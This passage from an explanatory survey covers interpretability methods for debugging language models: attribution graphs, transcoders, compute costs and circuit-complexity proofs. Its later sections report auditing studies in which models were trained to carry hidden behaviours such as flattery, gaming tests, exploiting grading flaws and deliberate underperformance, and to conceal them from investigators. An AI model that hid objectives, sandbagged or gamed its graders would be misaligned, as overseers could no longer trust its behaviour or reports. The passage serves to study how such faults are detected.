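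A broader test by Ameisen and colleagues didn't depend on choosing favourable examples. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical ordering. In another test, they made the same change to the copy and the original. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of them.

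### Debugging a hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, because merely disrupting the computation would be unlikely to produce California's capital. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both routes.

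They then investigated a fault in which Haiku credited a researcher with someone else's work. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. It responded that it could not confidently name a paper when asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

The known-person signal that Ameisen described on the podcast may explain this. On the Batson question, "can't answer" features promoted the refusal. They received input from features that are active in any conversation with a user and from features for unfamiliar names. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, Haiku invented a paper for Batson too.

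On the Karpathy question, several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the "can't answer" features more active, and eventually Haiku declined to answer. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not give a correct title.

The researchers could not have found this from the Karpathy graph alone. By default, a graph includes only active features, and the important fact here was that the "can't answer" features were not active enough. They identified these features by comparing questions about known and unknown people.

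The diagnosis is also incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than normal activations to have interesting effects. Suppressing the known-answer features wouldn't be a good repair, because on the Jordan question it sometimes made Haiku answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

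Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. Even in those examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Still, people can follow some computations once a program has condensed them, so the third premise is false as a general rule. But an engineer can't count on the graphs to explain a particular bug.

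### Why the model attended to a word

Attention is one of the largest gaps in these graphs. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Models commonly have heads that find an earlier copy of the current word, here "Aunt", and attend to whatever came after it.

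The same gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active after the letter B, but did not show how the model had picked 1945 over the other dates. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

An attention score comes from multiplying a query by a key, so explaining it requires pairs of features, one from each token. If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs to consider. To address this, the research group OpenMOSS trained sparse substitutes for attention as well as for the MLPs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, can now draw attribution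 graphs that use these substitutes for Qwen3-1.7B. A user can select part of the attention substitute and see which pairs of features made it attend from one token to another.

ACC++, a method from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explains attention without a substitute network. Let x be the residual stream at the token that attends and y the one at the token it attends to. The score is:

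xᵀ Ω y = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

The matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits it into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each pair with a strength σₖ. Since x is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the network, the score is also a sum, with one term for each combination of an earlier part and a direction. Franco and colleagues call these combinations signals.

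ACC++ ranks the signals with integrated gradients, then removes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed signals are its explanation for that attention. It does the same for the key side, then repeats the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals. On the name-copying task with Mary and John, the resulting graphs for Gemma 2 2B averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for the previous version of the method.

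A language model then wrote a short description of each signal. By the researchers' statistical test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The largest model had the lowest share, which is discouraging, though the models differ in more than size.

In GPT-2 small, one attention head copies the right name whether that name comes first or second in the opening sentence. When the name comes second, the head relies on earlier heads that mark it as the second item of a pair, but when it comes first, the head uses more general clues from the structure of the sentence. An engineer who traced only one of these prompts might wrongly assume that the same explanation held for the other.

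ACC++ has the opposite limitation to the original attribution graphs. If an MLP sends a signal to a head, ACC++ identifies the MLP but doesn't trace what caused the MLP to send it.

### Error terms

The error terms appear in a graph as nodes with no inputs and no readable meaning, so a path traced back to one stops there. In a representative graph from the research model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% came from the words of the prompt.

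The problem is worst on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for debugging, since failures often come from unusual inputs.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report in a joint review that error nodes still block many important paths. When they compared several designs on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones with a similar number of weights, though not dramatically. Giving per-layer transcoders an extra direct connection from input to output made their imitations more accurate, but did not increase the share of influence that could be traced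 back to the prompt.

One way to avoid error terms is to build the graph from the model's own neurons, as researchers at Transluce did for subject-verb agreement. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons gave worse graphs than transcoders in their tests, but still expected neuron-based graphs to yield useful insights.

### Long prompts and single cases

Graphs grow quickly with the length of the prompt. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have 235,000 feature nodes before pruning. Programs therefore usually build only the important part of the graph. They start at the output, find the nodes that influence it most, work backwards from those, and stop after exploring a set number. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free software library for making attribution graphs, includes at most 7,500 features by default. Everything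 left unexplored counts as error, so the graph could easily leave out a cause spread thinly over a long document.

Each graph also explains only one output on one prompt. In the graph for Haiku adding 36 and 59, for example, one set of paths estimates the size of the answer while another computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed.

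This explains how the model computes one sum, but not how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such structure into many separate features, each for a particular combination of inputs. The graph therefore offers something like Creel's run transparency, which may be enough to debug a single wrong answer.

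### When a transcoder skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still give the wrong account of how the network computes them. Researchers have demonstrated this with a toy network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and works out whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes:

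e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Either e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and either g or h is 1 if c and d differ. All the others are 0. The second layer then computes:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The result is 1 only if both pairs differ, so the second layer depends on the results of the first.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features responded to particular combinations of inputs and supplied the final answer directly. A graph made from this transcoder would contain one step where the network takes two. Per-layer transcoders can't skip a step like this, and they recovered the second step.

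The training loss encourages such shortcuts. The penalty on a feature depends on ‖dᵢ‖, the combined length of all its output weights. If a feature writes to four layers with weights of length 1 each, that length is √4 = 2. Four separate features with weights of length 1 would total 4, so the single feature is penalized less even when the real computation has several stages.

Something similar may happen in real language models. Researchers compared the two kinds of transcoder on Gemma 2 2B as it completed the MIT licence, a standard free-software licence. In the cross-layer graph, the word "sell" came almost directly from features of the input words, as if the model had memorised the passage. The per-layer graph also contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering against those features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

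The cross-layer transcoder therefore seems to have missed a real step. Nobody knows Gemma's true computation, though, so we can't tell from the comparison which graph is closer to it overall. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their Copenhagen example, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark may strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. An engineer who relies on the order of the steps should probably make both kinds of graph and test any step that appears in only one.

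### Uses on newer models

The tools now work on many models released since Claude 3.5 Haiku. Transcoders for *circuit-tracer* are available for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights, OpenAI's 20-billion-weight GPT-OSS, and Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights. People had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review.

Many findings from these open tools concern small models and repeat earlier work. In Gemma 2 2B, researchers again found the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, they found features that mark where a clause ends. Changing these features altered how the model continued an ambiguous sentence such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Both models are older than Haiku. Lin and colleagues present the Dallas example for the newer Qwen3-1.7B, with attention included.

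Researchers have also used related methods on larger recent models. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6's answer of 491. The Claude study is closer to ordinary debugging, because the researchers started with a puzzling answer and looked for its cause.

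## How much computing and labour tracing takes

Tracing a single prompt takes billions of times less computing power than training the model, whereas the fourth premise of the strong claim holds that the two are comparable. Building the dictionaries that make a trace readable takes far more computing power than the trace itself, but a company builds them only once for each model and can then trace any number of prompts.

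### The cost of one prompt

Engineers count computing in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A forward pass, which computes an output from an input, takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N weights. The backward pass takes about 4N, half of it for the activations and half for the weights. Training on D tokens then costs about:

C = 6ND

This rule of thumb leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which matter for very long texts.

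Suppose a company trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the model fails on a prompt of 1,000 tokens. One forward and one backward pass over the prompt cost this share of training:

(6N × 1,000) / (6N × 15 × 10¹²) = 1 / (15 × 10⁹)

That share is one 15-billionth, and it is the same for a model of any size because N cancels out. For a model with 405 billion weights, like the largest Llama 3, the two passes take about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. An H100 running at half its top speed would do that in about five seconds, although the model's weights would not fit on one chip.

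Reproducing a failure takes only forward passes. If the model fails once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 1,000 runs to see one failure, and these cost one 45-millionth of training. (Tracing an output to the pretraining data is a separate problem, and scanning a whole corpus for causes can cost as much as training did.)

### Testing millions of parts

With one forward pass for each ablation, testing all the latents in a dictionary of two million, the size that Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use, on the 1,000-token prompt would cost:

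2N × 1,000 × 2,000,000 = 4 × 10⁹ N

Training took 9 × 10¹³ N operations, where N is the number of weights, so the test takes about 0.004% as much computing as training. For a model with 405 billion weights, the test would take about 900 hours on one H100. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Xiao and Aranguri paid, that would cost about $2,250. A company could afford to run the test for one serious failure, but not for every complaint.

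An engineer can easily reduce the computing in two ways. The first is to skip latents that are never active on the prompt. If 100 are active at each token, at most 100,000 are active anywhere in the prompt, and ablating only those takes 45 hours or less instead of 900. The second is to use gradient attribution, which needs only one forward and one backward pass, about 670,000 times less computing than two million ablations.

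The estimates can be wrong, so engineers still have to test the best candidates. If an engineer steers with each of 100 latents and generates 100 answers of 500 tokens per latent, the total is five million tokens, which takes about one nine-millionth of the computing used in training. Doing the same for all two million latents would take 0.2%.

Testing combinations takes far more computing. Two million latents form about two trillion pairs, and ablating every pair on one prompt would take about 44 times as much computing as training. The fourth premise is therefore true of exhaustive searches for parts that act together, such as a main part and its backup. Researchers avoid such searches by narrowing the candidates first, as they did when looking for backup heads in GPT-2 small.

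### Gemma Scope

Somebody must train a dictionary before any of this can be done. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first large public collections of such dictionaries, more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The collection covers every layer of the models with about 2 and 9 billion weights, and a few layers of the 27-billion-weight model.

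Building the collection took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². Training a 9-billion-weight model on 8 trillion tokens would take about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly seven times as much. Building a complete set of tools can therefore take a noticeable fraction of the computing power used in training. This is the best evidence for the fourth premise.

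Much of the computing went into making the collection complete. Lieberum and colleagues trained over 2,000 dictionaries, covering three places in each layer at several sizes and degrees of sparsity. Training a single dictionary takes far less. For one with 131,000 latents, each batch of 4,096 activation vectors took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, which were already several years old. At that rate, training on 8 billion tokens, or about two million batches, would take about a day. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment used a larger dictionary, but it too covered only one layer.

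Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to *Gemma Scope*, in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights. It includes sparse autoencoders and per-layer transcoders for every layer of every size, but cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used to build its attribution graphs, only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion weights.

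### Why cross-layer transcoders are expensive

A cross-layer feature needs a separate set of output weights for every layer it can write to, while a per-layer feature needs only one set. In a model with L layers, a feature in the first layer has L sets, a feature in the second has L − 1, and a feature in the last has one. The number of output matrices is therefore:

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

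A model with 16 layers needs 136 matrices instead of 16, and a model with 80 layers needs 3,240 instead of 80. If each layer has F features and the residual stream has d numbers, each matrix contains F × d weights. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the total number of weights.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computing it would take to train such transcoders for two Gemma 2 models, assuming that H100s run at half their top speed. The last row of the table gives an estimate, based on the 6ND rule, for a hypothetical model with 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and 65,536 features per layer.

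| Model | Features | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $525 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | $9,600 |
| 80-layer model | 5.2 million | 8 billion | 8.6 × 10²² | 48,000 | $120,000 |

The transcoder for the 9-billion-weight model would take about 1.6% as much computing as training such a model on 8 trillion tokens. If the 80-layer model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its transcoder would take about 1.4% as much computing as the model's training.

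An 80-layer model probably needs more features, though. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. With those numbers, the computing required for the 80-layer model rises to about 16% of that used to train it.

Most of that arithmetic is unnecessary. Only a few hundred features are active at each token. The rest contribute zero, so a program can skip their output weights. Ameisen and colleagues had not done this, but estimated that it could in principle cut the computing by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 40 for the 80-layer model. They also found that cross-layer transcoders performed at least as well as per-layer ones for the same training compute, because they need fewer features to reach the same performance.

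*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper, reports that skipping inactive features made the computing needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. To save more computing, the team started each multi-layer dictionary from per-layer dictionaries it had already trained. It went through the layers in order and left out features that nearly duplicated ones it had already chosen.

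Neither step reduces the number of weights, which still grows with the square of depth. The output matrices of the 80-layer example hold 1.7 trillion weights, or 3.5 terabytes at two bytes each. Training needs several times that much memory for gradients and running averages.

Using the tools also takes computing. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team recommends per-layer transcoders for attribution graphs. For the bigger models, it suggests using 16,000 features per layer rather than 262,000, because this kind of analysis can take a very large amount of computing. The team has also made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so further reductions in computing may have to come from elsewhere.

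### Storing activations

The petabytes come from saving activations to train the dictionaries on. For one vector per layer, the storage needed for each token is:

layers × numbers per vector × bytes per number

In the 80-layer model, each token's activations take 80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes. Activations for a 1,000-token prompt take 1.3 gigabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Activations for 8 billion tokens take about 10 petabytes. Transcoders learn from both the input and the output of each MLP, which doubles the storage needed.

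Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in four bytes. For 8 billion tokens, the data from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model took up about 100 tebibytes of storage, and the whole project took up about 20 pebibytes. A tebibyte is about 10% more than a terabyte, and a pebibyte is about 13% more than a petabyte.

The researchers stored the activations instead of recomputing them each time because they wanted to train many dictionaries on the same data. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. A team that knows its settings in advance and trains only one dictionary can compute activations as it goes and skip the storage.

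Only training the dictionary requires the archive. An engineer who downloads a finished dictionary to investigate one prompt needs only the model and a few gigabytes of activations to use it.

### Cheaper tools in 2026

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe free software that makes cross-layer transcoders practical for a university group. They trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with 65,536 features per layer. By the formula above, this transcoder has about 20 billion weights, far more than the model it imitates. Training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s, which would cost about $340 at $2.50 an hour for each chip.

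Once few enough features are active, the software saves computing by looking up only those features' output weights. It also rounds activations to 8-bit numbers and compresses them, which cut the archive for this run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The rounding introduces an error of 12.5%, which may matter for subtle features. The finished transcoders for this model and GPT-2 accounted for about 70–80% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs.

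The run also shows that counting FLOP can underestimate computing time. By the 6ND rule, the arithmetic should take about 20 H100-hours at half the chips' peak speed, but the run took 136. Moving data probably took some of the extra time, since a cross-layer transcoder sends far more data between chips than a per-layer one. The costs in the table may be too low for the same reason.

Another way to save computing is to avoid testing connections one at a time. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced CircuitLasso, which looks for connections in recorded activations. It runs the model on many inputs and saves the latents at two layers. It then looks for a small set of earlier latents that predicts each later one, by minimising

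‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

Z₁ and Z₂ hold the activations of the earlier and later latents, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from latent i to latent j. The penalty sets most of these strengths to zero. The method needs one forward pass per input and no backward passes.

The researchers tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks in small transformers whose true circuits are known, this time using the transformers' own parts instead of latents. It averaged 3.2 errors per circuit, mostly missed connections, and took 16 seconds. An established gradient method averaged 3.0 errors and took 49 seconds. On Gemma 2 9B, the researchers looked for latents that made a classifier rely on gender when guessing a person's profession. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method based on interventions.

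This approach's weakness is that it learns from correlations. In GPT-2 small, it connected a latent for hunger and thirst to one for words such as "himself". Yin and colleagues call this connection spurious and attribute it to the two often appearing in the same sentences. They warn against reading the connection strengths as exact causal effects. An engineer could use the method to choose candidates with little computation, then test them by ablation.

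### Proofs that finding the smallest circuit is hard

The less demanding methods are all shortcuts, and there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any shortcut can always work. A circuit is sufficient for an output if the model still produces that output when an engineer ablates everything else. The smallest sufficient circuit would be an attractive explanation because it contains nothing unnecessary. But a network with 300 parts has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible circuits. Checking them all is impossible because it would take far more computing than has ever been used to train a model.

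A cleverer search might avoid checking them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether one exists for networks made only of MLP layers. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, they proved that many versions of the problem are intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

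Some of the proofs that small circuits are hard to find start from the clique problem. The problem is to decide, from a list of who knows whom at a party, whether there is a group of a given size, say 20 guests, who all know one another. Such a group is called a clique, and no known method solves the problem quickly for every large party. The proofs show how to turn any party into a network whose small circuits correspond to cliques. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly, and almost nobody thinks that is possible.

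Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't always make the task easier. In a 2023 talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij presented a proof that a version of the task cannot be approximated either. The later paper extends such results to several kinds of approximation.

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every possible network, including networks designed to be difficult, but they don't show that the networks people train are among the hard ones. Scheduling airline crews is also intractable in the worst case, yet airlines produce good schedules every day. But nobody has shown that trained language models are easy cases.

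Debugging seldom requires the smallest circuit. Suppose an output appears when its inputs total at least 6, and three parts supply 6, 3 and 3. An engineer who tries removing the parts in that order can remove the first, because the other two still total 6, but must then keep both of those. The resulting circuit has two parts, although the first part alone would have been enough. However, the search took only three runs, and the circuit it found does produce the output. For two million latents, one such pass takes the same 0.004% of training compute as ablating each latent separately. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some less demanding searches like this one are tractable.

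In this example, an engineer who repaired only the two parts in that circuit would leave the fault in place, because the part supplying 6 could still cause it. The engineer would see this on running the prompt again. Checking a repair on one prompt is quick, even when finding the best explanation is not, but checking it on every possible prompt is much harder.

### Access to the weights and the hardware

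For most outsiders, access to the model is a bigger obstacle than the number of operations. Just loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). This requires more than a dozen H100s spread over several machines, even if the experiment takes only seconds.

The computing and labour required seem to have affected which models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, even though much better open models were available. Some faults, including several training instabilities, also appear in small models, but studying a fault specific to a large model requires access to that model.

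The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models loaded on its own machines so that researchers can share one running copy. A researcher uses nnsight, a free software library, to describe an experiment in a few lines of code, such as setting three neurons to 10 at the last token. The library turns the code into a list of operations and sends the list to NDIF, which carries out the operations as the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked for. Several people can use the same copy without affecting one another's experiments.

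The computing itself is quick. On a machine with four H100s, patching activations for a batch of 32 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B took about a third of a second, and loading the model took six seconds. The researchers found that for models with 3 billion weights or more, running an experiment remotely was faster than running it on their own machine. They also ran a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B.

Shared hardware doesn't help with models whose weights are secret. NDIF gives no access to Claude or OpenAI's GPT-4. Its builders say companies could offer a similar service without revealing their weights, but outsiders would still need a company's permission to trace a fault in its model.

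### Labour

A person who spent one minute labelling each of the 30 million features in Anthropic's largest Haiku transcoder would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, so researchers have language models write the labels. The software from Draye and colleagues collects example passages for all the features in one pass over a large sample of text, typically around 10 million tokens.

Labelling the features takes little computing. If the labelling model processes 2,000 tokens per feature, 30 million features require 60 billion tokens. Processing a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one, so for a labelling model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this is about 0.13% of the computing used to train it.

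McDougall and colleagues also checked their labels with a language model and no human raters. Latents that were active more often tended to get slightly worse scores.

Getting labels right is harder than producing them. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled Haiku's addition features from examples of text. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this because addition is simple enough to chart a feature's activity for every pair of small numbers. No such chart exists for features involved in refusing a request. A language model that labels features from the same kind of examples will probably make similar mistakes.

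An engineer investigating one failure has far fewer features to read. At one minute per node, the pruned graphs described earlier, with 55 and 236 nodes, would take about one hour and four hours to read, respectively. If only a quarter of prompts give a satisfying graph, as Lindsey and colleagues found, each success would take an average of between 4 and 16 hours, not counting experiments. Computing the same graphs may take minutes. The 107 seconds reported for CircuitLasso on Gemma 2 9B also don't include the time a person spent deciding which latents were related to gender.

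AI systems have begun to take over more of this work, as in the goblin investigation and the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's study, GPT-5 described what the provocative latent responded to. But people still have to check such work, which METR's investigators often found unreliable.

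## What a successful trace proves and what it leaves open

A trace can take little effort and be accurate, yet still leave out most of what a model does. The fifth premise of the strong claim is that such a trace is not enough. Whether that's true depends on what the engineer wants to establish. Explaining one output takes less evidence than finding the cause of a recurring fault, and showing that a model has no serious faults left takes far more than either.

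To explain one output, an engineer reproduces it, changes the suspected cause and checks that the output changes as the explanation predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as predicted. The prediction was specific and could easily have failed. Their graph left out most of Haiku's computation and may have misdescribed some of the rest, but the experiment still supports the one step they tested, from the Texas features to the answer.

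A recurring fault is measured as a rate, so the evidence has to cover many cases. Removing the suspected cause should lower the rate, including on prompts not used in the search. Xiao and Aranguri came close to this standard when they changed 30,000 of OLMo 2's training pairs and harmful answers fell by up to 78%. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is convincing but rests mainly on correlations.

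No number of successful traces can establish that a model has no serious faults left, because that claim covers every input the model might receive, including those nobody has tried. An engineer can only search for faults and estimate how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Researchers estimate this likelihood by planting faults themselves.

### Blind tests with planted faults

In an auditing game, one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known game with human investigators in March 2025. They had trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and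 training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

This suggests that access matters a great deal, but there were only four teams, and the successful ones had access to both the weights and the data, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In a later game, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones underperforming on purpose.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator, because people can't play the same game twice once they know the answer. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or writing code that passes only the given tests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it.

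Many of these models confessed when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The researchers had a language model rewrite the confessions to reveal nothing, then trained each model on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, which made those models harder to expose.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools. Some of the results were:

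| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many openings that the model must use for its answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

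The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and the investigator reads the responses. When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary conversation.

### How much internal tools added

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or change activations, including sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

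Internal tools sometimes revealed behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. One model opposed AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose latents pointed to government and regulation. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs when the second model wrote openings for the answers.

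Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't test whether the solutions were fake. Steering towards honesty was misleading because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

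The investigator couldn't search a model's training data, so the benchmark doesn't show how internal tools compare with searching that data. Training data was decisive in several cases involving real models. For example, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested why Claude sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, but the faulty training examples confirmed the cause.

AuditBench probably understates how useful internal tools are, since a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. But the test is too easy in other ways, because the investigator knew that someone had planted a behaviour, so it never had to decide whether a model was faulty, and it could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so faults that ordinary training spreads more widely through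 the model may be harder to find.

These success rates show how little a clean audit proves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault, and an audit finds such faults 58% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a fault is:

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%

On the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all the tools was about 22%. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers a 10% chance of a problem only to 8%.

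### Checking an automated investigator

Unlike a planted fault, an ordinary computation usually has no known answer to check an explanation against, so researchers often test an automated investigator by asking it to repeat published work. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six circuits that people had already analysed in small models. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a list of each circuit's parts, and it designed its own experiments to work out what each part did, averaging about 14 tool calls per part. GPT-5 then compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones.

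The agent's answers often agreed with the experts', but a simpler system that read one fixed batch of results and designed no experiments did about as well. Haklay and colleagues found reasons to distrust the comparison.

One problem was that the agent's underlying model, Claude, could already give an answer without running any experiment. When asked about the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed specific attention heads and their roles. This would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. For other tasks, it could guess a plausible account from the prompts alone.

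To find out whether the agent was using its evidence, the researchers corrupted the evidence. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

An agent relying only on memory should be equally accurate at any α. Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so memory can't explain all of the agent's performance. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it was partly relying on memory.

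The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ), and separately those that decide what it copies (OV). The distance between the heads is:

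distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much each swap changed the next-token probabilities, and is zero if nothing changed. An agent's grouping of heads scores well if the distances between heads in the same group are small compared with those between heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups for the name-copying circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that the agent has described their job correctly.

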